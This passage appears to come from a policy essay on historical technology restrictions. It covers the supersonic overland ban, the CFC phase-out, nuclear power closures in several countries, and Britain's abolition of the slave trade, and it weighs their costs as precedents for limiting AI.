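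The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, counts Concorde as a failure. Its fares were high and it carried at most 125 passengers, so a small fall in demand could wipe out its profits. It flew for 27 years with the support of two governments, and nobody updated the 1960s design. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, part of a 1980 study for Congress, lists fuel costs, passenger numbers and route lengths alongside environmental limits as influences on whether supersonic aircraft could be profitable. Forecasters at the time still thought ocean routes could support 300 to 500 supersonic airliners of a more advanced type.

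If they were right, the ban over land did not doom the industry, and the rise in fuel prices after 1973 better explains Concorde's failure. But the ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. With access to those routes, a manufacturer could have built more aircraft and spread the development cost across them. Korzekwa makes a similar point about nuclear power. Poor economics probably did more than the ban to keep supersonic airliners rare, although the ban made the economics worse.

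### Lifting the ban after fifty years

On 6 June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The agency missed that deadline. It published a proposal on 2 July 2026 and invited comments until 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026). In August it also simplified the environmental review of flight tests. A bill on supersonic flight was before Congress that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA has until mid-2027 to finalize its standards, according to Daleo's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (2026), and the 1973 ban applies until a final rule replaces it.

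The restriction has lasted more than fifty years, but it was little tested for much of that time because few companies were trying to build an aircraft that it would have stopped. Start-ups announced new designs in the 2010s, Congress told the FAA in 2018 to take the lead on supersonic policy, and the order to repeal the ban came seven years later. This is roughly what Barnett and colleagues would predict. The order was titled *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, the same ambition that Halaby had urged on Kennedy.

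However, the expected harm has also fallen. The FAA says pilots can now fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. Its proposal would allow such flights only if the boom's pressure at the surface is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 2, so Concorde would still be illegal over land. The government would stop restricting speed but keep protecting people from the noise, which was the purpose of the ban.

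The value of the flights is also unclear, since the FAA estimates that the new rule would save $2.4 million in paperwork but doesn't estimate what the flights would be worth. The repeal is evidence that a government may drop a restriction once companies want the technology again and the harm looks avoidable. It would be stronger evidence for the objection if the aircraft were as loud as before.

### How far industry depended on CFCs

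Supersonic aircraft also helped make ozone a political issue. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told a House committee that exhaust from a large fleet might thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. Three years later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy ozone too.

CFCs had replaced refrigerants that could catch fire or poison people. By 1987 manufacturers were also using them in air conditioners, insulating foam and hospital sterilisers, and to clean electronics. Lieberman, in *The High Cost of Cool*, valued American cooling equipment that used CFCs at more than $100 billion. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) used figures of 100,000 chillers, the machines that cool large buildings, and 100 million car air conditioners.

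The armed forces also depended on CFCs. Military specifications set the standard for much of industry, and defence plants cleaned parts with the solvent CFC-113. The campaign group CPEO found that 29 of the 100 American plants reporting the largest CFC-113 emissions in 1989 belonged to defence contractors or made nuclear weapons. Judged only by how widely they were used, CFCs would count as a central technology.

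The treaty restricted the production of CFCs but not their use, so the figures overstate the threat to this equipment. Owners could keep a refrigerator until it wore out and refill a chiller from recycled or stockpiled supplies.

### What people expected the ban to cost

In the 1970s a senior executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told senators that there was no concrete evidence that they harmed ozone. European companies warned that controls would destroy tens of thousands of jobs. Official forecasts were much less alarming. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that the treaty's 50 per cent cut, and a freeze on related chemicals called halons, would cost the United States $21 billion up to 2075, in 1985 dollars. At the agency's discount rate of 2 per cent a year, that is equivalent to about $500 million a year, or around 0.01 per cent of US output in 1985.

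That estimate assumed that industry would adopt substitutes quickly. For a stricter option, in which the United States cut its use by 80 per cent, the agency estimated a cost of $24 billion to $65 billion. Lieberman wrote after governments had decided on a full ban to take effect by 1996, which he expected to cost far more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the free-market group that published his study, puts his forecast at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years, for cooling alone. Even this is only about 0.06 to 0.14 per cent of American output a year, so the ban was cheap for the country as a whole by the forecasts of both its critics and its supporters.

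The actual costs are harder to establish. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of marginal cost, the cost of cutting CFC use by one more unit, with later estimates based on market prices. Forecasts from 1986 were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the types most common in foams and cooling, but slightly too low for CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low. The common claim that everyone overestimated the cost is therefore only partly true.

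CFCs are fairly typical in this respect. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) examined 25 environmental and safety rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* and found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 and too low for 6.

Later assessments also depended on who made them. *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, written at DuPont in the 1990s, still called the economic costs high. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, an EPA publication, stressed that more efficient replacement equipment was saving its owners $480 million a year in electricity by 2000. Part of that saving would have come anyway as owners replaced worn-out machines.

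The companies that made CFCs may have lost less than those that used them, because a limit on supply raises the price of what producers can still sell. The EPA expected these higher prices to cost American customers an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000, and feared that producers would delay substitutes to keep the income. But DuPont had already changed its position in 1986. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, thinks DuPont was worried about its reputation, that CFCs were not especially profitable, and that American companies expected to profit from the replacements. Britain's largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted for longer and then reached a similar view. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch, and patents let producers profit from the substitutes.

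### Which uses had substitutes

How easily users could do without CFCs varied a great deal.

| Use | Substitutes in 1987 | What replaced CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Hydrocarbon gases, pumps and roll-ons, already on sale | The same products |
| Cleaning electronics | Some water-based methods, but many specifications required CFC-113 | New cleaning methods, and soldering that needs no cleaning |
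| Foams | Other gases for some foams, often with poorer insulation | HCFCs at first, then mostly hydrocarbons and HFCs |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | Known chemicals that companies had not finished testing | HFC-134a, in equipment designed for it, and later hydrocarbons |
| Large chillers | HCFC-22, already on sale, for some machines | HCFCs and HFCs, as owners converted or replaced machines |

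Some of the substitutes for CFCs were only temporary. HCFCs are related to CFCs but do less damage to ozone, and governments later agreed to phase them out too. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

CFCs were easiest to give up in spray cans. American consumers had more than halved their purchases of aerosols in the 1970s after hearing about the danger to ozone, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Sunstein remarks that giving up spray cans was no real hardship. Hydrocarbons, the new propellants, were also cheaper. In 1992 the National Academies put their price at $0.65 a kilogram, compared with $2.25 for CFCs. But hydrocarbons burn, so a factory had to spend about $100,000 on each production line to handle them safely.

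Replacing CFCs in cooling was much harder, and the treaty did more to create the substitutes there. The GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the coming rules had led chemical companies to speed up their testing and development of substitutes. Dugoua's patent counts are evidence against European officials' suspicion that American companies had secretly developed the replacements before the treaty.

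Governments were taking the risk that the new chemicals would be late, and the EPA estimated the effect of a two-year delay. The delay would hardly matter if industry was quick to recycle CFCs and plug leaks. If industry was slow to take these steps, the delay would add more than $10 billion to what customers paid producers and make the 20 per cent cut due in 1993 difficult to achieve. Negotiators could accept the first cuts without knowing exactly which chemicals would replace CFCs in refrigerators, because there were cheap ways to use less in the meantime.

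In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFCs before substitutes were ready for many uses. This is a problem for a strict version of the view that states give up only what they can already replace. However, governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1990, when research on the substitutes was well advanced.

### Inhalers, methyl bromide and halons

The treaty's exemptions allow a more controlled test of how much replaceability mattered. The same governments applied the same rules to many uses at once, so differences in timing should show its effect. The governments treated each use separately from the start. In 1989 the expert panels working for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) produced individual reports on cooling, foams, solvents and other uses.

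Industrial countries stopped producing CFCs at the end of 1995, except for uses that were necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. The main exception was inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases. Inhalers work much like spray deodorants and contained the same gases. Yet the United States banned CFCs in deodorants in 1978 and allowed them in inhalers until 2008 for the most common asthma drug and until 2013 for a few others. Drug companies had to find a new propellant, redesign the device and then show in trials that patients received the right dose. The difference between inhalers and deodorants is strong evidence that the speed of the phase-out depended on how easily CFCs could be replaced.

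Industrial countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that farmers put into the soil to kill pests, by 2005, except where growers had no workable alternative and would otherwise suffer serious disruption. For that year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of what it had used in 1991, largely for strawberries and tomatoes. European growers of the same crops stopped using the gas several years before the Americans did. Differences in soil and climate may explain some of the gap, but American growers also lobbied hard for the exemptions, so the judgment that a use was irreplaceable was partly political.

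Halons are an exception to this pattern. They put out fires in aircraft and tanks, where nothing else worked as well, yet industrial countries stopped producing them in 1994, two years before they stopped producing CFCs. This was possible because large stocks already existed, and airlines and armed forces could keep using recycled halons for decades. A production ban is easier to accept when users can keep using what they already have. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly let people keep using existing AI models.

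The lack of a substitute delayed the bans on CFCs in inhalers and methyl bromide in farming but did not prevent them. The exemptions shrank as alternatives improved, and both eventually ended in the United States. But these were small markets, and inhalers used roughly 1 per cent of the CFCs that the world had once produced. We cannot infer from these cases what governments would have done if nobody had found a new refrigerant.

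### Why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto did not

Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, most of them from burning fossil fuels. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Sunstein argues that the treaties fared differently mainly because American officials expected different costs and benefits for the United States.

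The table gives the estimates he uses, in billions of dollars. The American figures are in 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 325 |
| Benefits if the United States acted alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Benefits to the world | about 1,130 | 96 |
| Costs to the world | 235 | 217 to 338 |

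The Montreal figures, which come from different studies, cannot all be right, since the benefits to the United States are three times those to the whole world. The EPA, which supplied the American figure, expected the treaty to prevent more than three million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. The later world estimate covers the years to 2060 and includes only 333,500 prevented skin cancer deaths. But even if the EPA had overstated the American benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded its estimate of the costs.

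The Kyoto figures are less robust. Sunstein notes that they depend on how heavily analysts weigh the distant future and the chance of a climate catastrophe, and that other economists expected much greater damage. He uses them because they resemble what American officials believed at the time, and those beliefs are also the right test here.

On these numbers, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma and had no reason to cheat. Most of the value Sunstein counts was protection for Americans, so by AI Impacts' strict standard the Montreal Protocol hardly counts as resisting temptation. It is therefore a poor guide to whether rivals can restrain each other when each would gain by breaking an agreement.

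The comparison supports the objection less than it first appears to. Governments did restrict the cheap and replaceable good, and the United States refused to restrict the one its economy depended on. But Kyoto's expected cost was about 15 times Montreal's, while Montreal's expected benefit was about 300 times Kyoto's. Kyoto would have failed Sunstein's test even if it had cost the United States only $21 billion, because its expected benefit was $12 billion. With benefits on the scale of Montreal's, it would have passed easily despite its $325 billion cost. His explanation therefore implies that a state might restrict a technology at great expense if it expected to avoid a much larger harm to itself.

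Sunstein cautions that he has only two cases. He also thinks a harm people can picture has more influence than one they can't. The hole in the ozone layer and the link to skin cancer frightened Americans, even though most of the deaths the EPA predicted were many decades away. Climate change had no comparable image at the time.

Kyoto's benefits looked small partly because governments had designed the treaty without limits for China or India. Emissions in both countries were growing fast, so American cuts would have done little to slow warming. A limit on AI that left out a country able to build superintelligence would have the same weakness, even if its participants gave up very little.

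## Nuclear power phase-outs

Nuclear power is the best-known counter-example to the claim that societies give up only marginal or replaceable technologies. Several countries closed working reactors, and American utilities stopped ordering new ones, although experts had called nuclear power the energy of the future. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrain because people could burn coal, oil or gas instead. Economists have since measured what some of the replacements cost, so this argument can be checked against data.

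### What people expected

In the 1950s, Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", the historian Pope recounts in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. In 1973, President Nixon said that reactors would generate half of the country's electricity by 2000. A year earlier, the commission had forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994). That would have required roughly 800 to 1,500 large reactors, at about one gigawatt each. In 1993 the country had 109 reactors, with a total capacity of about 99 gigawatts, and it has built very few since.

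The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, so its forecasts are as suspect as the FAA's forecast for supersonic airliners. But private companies invested their own money based on similar expectations. General Electric and Westinghouse sold the first complete plants at a loss to create a market, and utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973.

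Official forecasts then fell quickly. The commission's lowest forecast for 2000 was 850 gigawatts in 1974, but its successor cut the figure to 625 a year later, according to a report by ORNL, a government laboratory. In 1979 GAO used a figure of 340 gigawatts for a scenario in which that year's accident at Three Mile Island had no lasting effect. The early forecasters had assumed that Americans would go on using energy as freely as they had in the 1960s. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that several models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated the country's energy needs in 2000.

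The choice of date therefore matters as much here as it did for leaded petrol. In 1972, officials expected nuclear power to become central to the American economy. By 1979, they expected less than half as much nuclear power, so a decision to stop building reactors gave up much less expected value than it would have in 1972.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Heninger argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation in 1975, kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer worth building. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight.

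Regulation became more expensive. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990, according to a study that Gielecki and Hewlett cite. In 1978 a typical plant with one reactor had one person in oversight for every 23 in production, and by 1990 it had almost as many in oversight as in production.

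But reactor orders had begun to collapse before any of this. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* reports that they cancelled 40 in the four years before Three Mile Island and 61 in the years after it. The rival explanation to Heninger's is that utilities no longer needed the plants and could not afford them.

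American demand for electricity grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only 2.9 per cent a year over the next two decades. Between 1973 and 2000, demand would have risen more than eightfold at the old rate but only doubled at the new one, reaching about a quarter of the level. If the forecasters of 1972 assumed the old rate, dividing their lowest forecast of nuclear capacity by four corrects for the slower growth. The result is a little over 200 gigawatts, still about twice what the country built. On this rough calculation, weaker demand explains more of the shortfall than everything else combined, but it leaves a large gap.

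Costs explain much of the rest. Gielecki and Hewlett give figures for 75 plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and without interest.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 |

Every group of plants cost at least twice the first estimate, and the real cost more than tripled in a decade. According to Gielecki and Hewlett, costs rose because utilities moved to very large reactors before they had much experience with smaller ones, the expected savings from size did not appear, and engineers designed most plants individually. Regulators also required changes during construction, partly because of the Three Mile Island accident.

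The high interest rates of the 1970s also raised costs, especially for nuclear plants, because construction makes up 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Every delay raised costs further. A group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original estimate. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

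These figures do not isolate the effect of regulation. Plants started in the mid-1970s were still under construction in 1979, so their costs include changes that regulators ordered after the accident. Pope reports that most studies found the cost of regulation largely justified on safety grounds, but justified rules could still have discouraged orders. He describes a spiral in which public opposition led to more regulation, regulation caused delays and higher costs, and these increased the opposition.

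Most plausibly, slower growth in demand and rising costs ended the American nuclear boom, and regulation made a recovery much harder. The American case is therefore a weak precedent for a ban. Utilities could still apply to build reactors, but after 1978 none ordered one for decades.

### Heninger on life without one industry

Heninger also thinks people are mistaken to expect a long halt in AI to end in disaster or tyranny, and his argument does not depend on why the nuclear industry stalled. He compares them to someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, who would probably have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. Growth was probably somewhat slower than it could have been, but other industries kept innovating.

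He exaggerates how much Americans did without. Utilities finished many of the reactors they had already ordered, and the nuclear share of electricity rose from 11 per cent in 1980 to 21 per cent in 1993. Coal and gas plants supplied most of the rest. The example is good evidence that a promising industry can stall without a catastrophe or a police state, but much weaker evidence about the consequences of halting a technology that has no substitute.

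Heninger adds that when regulation crushes an industry in its leading country, the industry rarely just moves abroad, because clusters of expertise are hard to rebuild. The evidence from nuclear power is mixed. American companies supplied 80 per cent of the world's commercial reactors before 1980, while European and Japanese companies built 45 per cent of the new ones between then and the early 1990s, so part of the business did move. But the number of reactors operating worldwide rose only from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, so foreign companies did not make up for the lost American growth.

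### Countries that closed working reactors

Elsewhere, governments deliberately shut reactors that were producing electricity. The table compares four of them with France, which kept its reactors.

| Country | Decision | Nuclear share of electricity then | Main replacements | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Referendums in 1987 | Under 5% | Oil, gas and imports | No agreed figure |
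| Germany | Return to closure by 2022, decided in 2011 | About 25% | Coal and imports | €3–8 billion a year |
| Japan | Shutdown after the 2011 accident | 25–30% | Imported gas, oil and coal, and energy saving | About ¥3.6 trillion in extra fuel in 2013, besides early deaths |
| Taiwan | "Nuclear-free homeland" policy, from 2016 | About 13% | Mainly imported gas | No agreed figure |
| France | Kept its reactors | More than 70% in recent years | None needed | None |

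Italians voted against nuclear power a year after the Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material across Europe. They gave up little of the electricity they were already using. Their larger loss was the option to build more reactors, and the value of that option depends on whether Italy would have built them as cheaply as France did.

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). After the party won power in 2016, its government let the island's six reactors close as their licences expired. Anthropocene Institute's *Save Maanshan* (2026), a pro-nuclear campaign page, estimates that Taiwan has lost 30 terawatt-hours of electricity by closing the last plant, and that replacing all of it with coal would have caused 742 early deaths. The actual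 number of deaths is probably lower, because Taiwan relied mainly on gas, which pollutes the air far less than coal.

### The German study

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens planned to close every German reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closures into the 2030s, then reversed itself within months of the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011. Eight of the 17 reactors never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023. The 2011 decision therefore cut roughly a decade from the use of a technology that Germany had already planned to give up.

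*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates what the phase-out cost. After 2011, wind and solar power also grew rapidly and coal became cheaper, so comparing Germany before and after the closures would mix their effects with those of the other changes.

*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes how researchers estimated the effects of closing nuclear reactors. They collected data from 2010 to 2019 on electricity production, prices and emissions, and used it to train an algorithm that predicts how much each power plant generates in a given hour, based on demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the transmission network. They ran the algorithm twice, once with the closures and once as if the reactors had kept running. The difference between the two runs gave the extra output of each coal and gas plant,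 from which they estimated the extra pollution and its effect on health.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha put the cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths caused by air pollution. The 2020 version of their study had put it at $12 billion. The model in that version implied about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to figures Winters gives in *The Unintended Consequences*. Since the published version lowered the cost, this death toll may also be too high. In the earlier model, coal replaced about two thirds of the lost nuclear output, a fall in net exports covered about a fifth, and gas replaced most of the rest.

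German output averaged about €3 trillion a year in that period, so the published estimate is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of it. That is at least five times the share of American output that the 1985 limit on lead in petrol was expected to cost, although only the German figure includes harm to health.

The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of radioactive waste that Germany will have to store. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think these benefits outweighed the losses. The Berlin research institute DIW (2021) took a more favourable view of the phase-out. It said that electricity prices rose by only a few euros per megawatt-hour after the first closures and soon fell back, and that new renewable power was cheaper than new reactors. Both points may be true, but they don't refute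 the study, because prices could have fallen for other reasons and the price of new reactors is irrelevant to the decision to close existing ones.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's government had not planned a phase-out before the accident. Its reactors stopped one after another for inspections and stayed shut while a new regulator wrote stricter rules, and none ran from September 2013 to August 2015. The economy ministry estimated that the additional imported fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion in 2013, or about 0.7 per cent of national output. AI Impacts says that limits on nuclear power have cost some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. Japan's additional fuel cost is in that range, but the German estimate is well below it.

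Japan also used less electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates how the government's energy-saving campaigns affected deaths, using differences in savings targets between regions and over time. Mortality rose significantly, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people followed official advice to use less air conditioning. According to Context, the study estimated 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, most of them among elderly people. Research by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, cited by Jarvis and colleagues, found that higher electricity prices also led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths in very cold weather.

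Japan's government could have avoided the summer deaths even with the reactors closed, by asking factories to save more electricity or telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on. But the country had lost more than a quarter of its electricity within about a year, and it had to act before it could build replacements. Germany had years to prepare for most of its closures, and its estimated death toll was much lower. The same substitute may work worse when a country has months rather than years to adopt it.

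### How good the substitutes were

Barnett and colleagues mainly ask whether a country that gives up a technology falls behind its rivals, and the evidence on that point supports them. In the earlier German model, the phase-out raised wholesale electricity prices by about 4 per cent. *Analyse der Effekte des Atomausstiegs auf die deutschen Großhandelsstrompreise 2023* (Schult, 2024) estimates that prices from mid-April to the end of 2023 would have been 1 to 8 per cent lower if the last three reactors, which had supplied about 7 per cent of demand, had stayed open. The average wholesale price that year was €95 per megawatt-hour in both Germany and France. Electricity trade between the two countries pulls their prices together, but the decision clearly did not put German industry at a large disadvantage.

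The measured losses count against the broader claim that nuclear power could be replaced with little harm. Coal supplied electricity at a similar price, but it also killed people. Those deaths do not appear in electricity bills or national output, so a country can suffer great harm without becoming less competitive. Schult also found that the earlier closures mattered much more than the final three. He calculates that if Germany had kept all that capacity alongside its present wind and solar power, it could now generate electricity with almost no carbon emissions.

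Germans may not have known they were making a sacrifice. In 2015, 81 per cent supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that they could easily picture a nuclear accident, and many remembered Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. If most voters thought they were replacing a dangerous energy source with a safer one, the German case shows that a state can restrict a valuable technology when the public underestimates its value. It is weaker evidence that a state would knowingly accept a loss of the same size.

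Electricity is central to every modern economy, but nuclear power is only one way of producing it. A factory can use electricity from coal just as well as electricity from uranium. So none of these phase-outs can refute the strictest version of the objection, which concerns technologies that do something nothing else can.

### Countries that depended on reactors for most of their electricity

France built its reactors because it had little coal, oil or gas of its own. In 2015 parliament voted to reduce the nuclear share of electricity to 50 per cent by 2025. The government later postponed the target by ten years, and parliament abolished it in 2023. France closed only one plant under this policy. France had the most to lose from a phase-out, and it abandoned even a partial limit, as one would expect if the objection is right.

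In 2003, when reactors supplied about 55 per cent of Belgium's electricity, its parliament passed a law to close them all between 2015 and 2025. The promise was easy to make because the first closures were twelve years away. As the dates approached, the government postponed several closures, and it eventually agreed with the owner, the French company Engie, to keep two reactors running until 2035. The other five closed between 2022 and 2025, removing almost two thirds of the country's nuclear capacity.

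Lithuania gave up the most. The Ignalina plant had two reactors of the same general type as those at Chernobyl, and the European Union made their closure a condition of membership. The second was supplying more than 70 per cent of Lithuania's electricity when it shut on the last day of 2009. In a 2008 referendum, almost 90 per cent of those who voted favoured keeping it open longer, but turnout was slightly too low for the result to count. After the closure, Lithuania imported more than half of its electricity, much of it from Russia.

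Lithuania gave up nuclear power while still getting most of its electricity from it. The substitute was expensive and politically risky, but Lithuania accepted the loss because it wanted to join the European Union, which also paid for much of the dismantling of the plant. A state may therefore give up something important to its economy if other states offer it something worth more. This worked because Lithuania was small and the European Union was large and rich. Compensating a country the size of the United States or China would be much harder.

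### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have since changed their minds. In February 2025 Japan dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target for it to supply about 20 per cent of the country's electricity by 2040. Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026, its first since the accident.

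Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Its government is negotiating to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones, and the two sides have extended the talks to 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared laws to forcibly nationalise the reactors if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* (2026) reports that Italy has joined Belgium in an alliance of 15 European Union countries that promote nuclear power.

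Taiwan's phase-out lasted the shortest time after completion. The island's last reactor, the second at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025. That month the legislature changed the law on reactor licences, and by September 2026 the regulator had finished reviewing a plan to restart the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). A restart referendum had failed in August 2025 because too few people voted in favour. On 28 November 2026 about 62 per cent of voters backed ending the nuclear-free policy, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).

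Fuel prices and rising electricity demand both contributed to the push to restart Taiwan's Maanshan nuclear plant. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 the state power company had spent over NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) more on gas than it would have at prewar prices, and that business groups were asking for a faster restart. Running Maanshan could have avoided only part of that extra spending, since gas supplies far more of Taiwan's electricity than the plant ever did. *Taiwan Nuclear Vote Puts Demand Debate Alongside Maanshan Safety Review* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government expects demand to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year until 2035. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its chip factories use a lot of electricity.

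The link with AI is more direct in the United States, where Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy power for data centres from closed nuclear plants that are due to reopen. Microsoft's 2024 agreement covers 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. A third plant, Palisades in Michigan, received permission in 2025 to return to service. Cheap gas helped make these reactors unprofitable, and their owners became interested in them again once large customers were willing to sign long contracts.

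These reversals support the looser version of the objection, that restraint becomes rarer as the stakes rise. Governments and companies gave up reactors when demand was flat and gas was cheap, and they wanted them back when conditions changed. But Italy's restriction has lasted almost forty years, and a government that changes its mind may not be able to restart its reactors. German owners have been dismantling theirs. In Belgium, engineers cut samples from the vessels of two closed reactors to find out how radioactive the waste would be. The sampling has probably made both reactors impossible to restart without new vessels, according to The Brussels Times' *Reactors in Doel and Tihange unlikely to be restarted after vessel sampling* (2026).

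## The slave trade and coal: giving up goods that economies depended on

Most of the restrictions described so far cost a country well under 1 per cent of its output, but Britain has twice given up something it relied on heavily. In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, which supplied labour to the colonies that grew more than half of the world's sugar. In 2024 Britain closed its last coal-fired power station, only twelve years after coal generated 39 per cent of its electricity.

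### Whether the slave trade was already in decline

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the economic decline of the sugar colonies prepared the way for abolition, which served the interests of British industrial capitalism. According to the historian Burnard, Williams thought that before this decline the slave trade had been highly profitable and the West Indies had been central to the British economy, from 1660 until the American Revolution. If Williams was right, Parliament banned a trade that the country no longer needed.

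Drescher (1977) argued in *Econocide* that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament abolished the slave trade, and that public campaigning had forced the government to damage the country's own economy.

The trade figures support Drescher's view. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income, and the West Indies accounted for about a fifth of Britain's overseas trade.

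Kaufmann and Pape say that historians now regard the idea of a decline before abolition as discredited. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's argument, but thought Drescher should have distinguished more clearly between the profits of the slave colonies and the weaknesses of their economies.

Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade caused much of the later fall in its colonies' share of world sugar production. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 the British colonies produced only 15 per cent of the world's sugar, so a historian looking back from that date might wrongly conclude that Britain had given up an industry that was already in decline.

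### What sixty years of suppression cost

After banning its own slave trade, Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading slaves. By adding up the losses in the table, Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and this campaign together cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
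| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation of £20 million to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade, including supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total because it overlaps with the supplies for slave traders.

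About three quarters of the loss is business that British firms no longer did. The article does not show how Kaufmann and Pape calculated each item, or whether they subtracted what the same ships, sailors and capital earned elsewhere. If they did not, their estimate is too high. The losses to the government and consumers come to 0.46 per cent a year, and some of that money went to planters who lived in England. Even this is higher than the estimated cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, most of them from disease.

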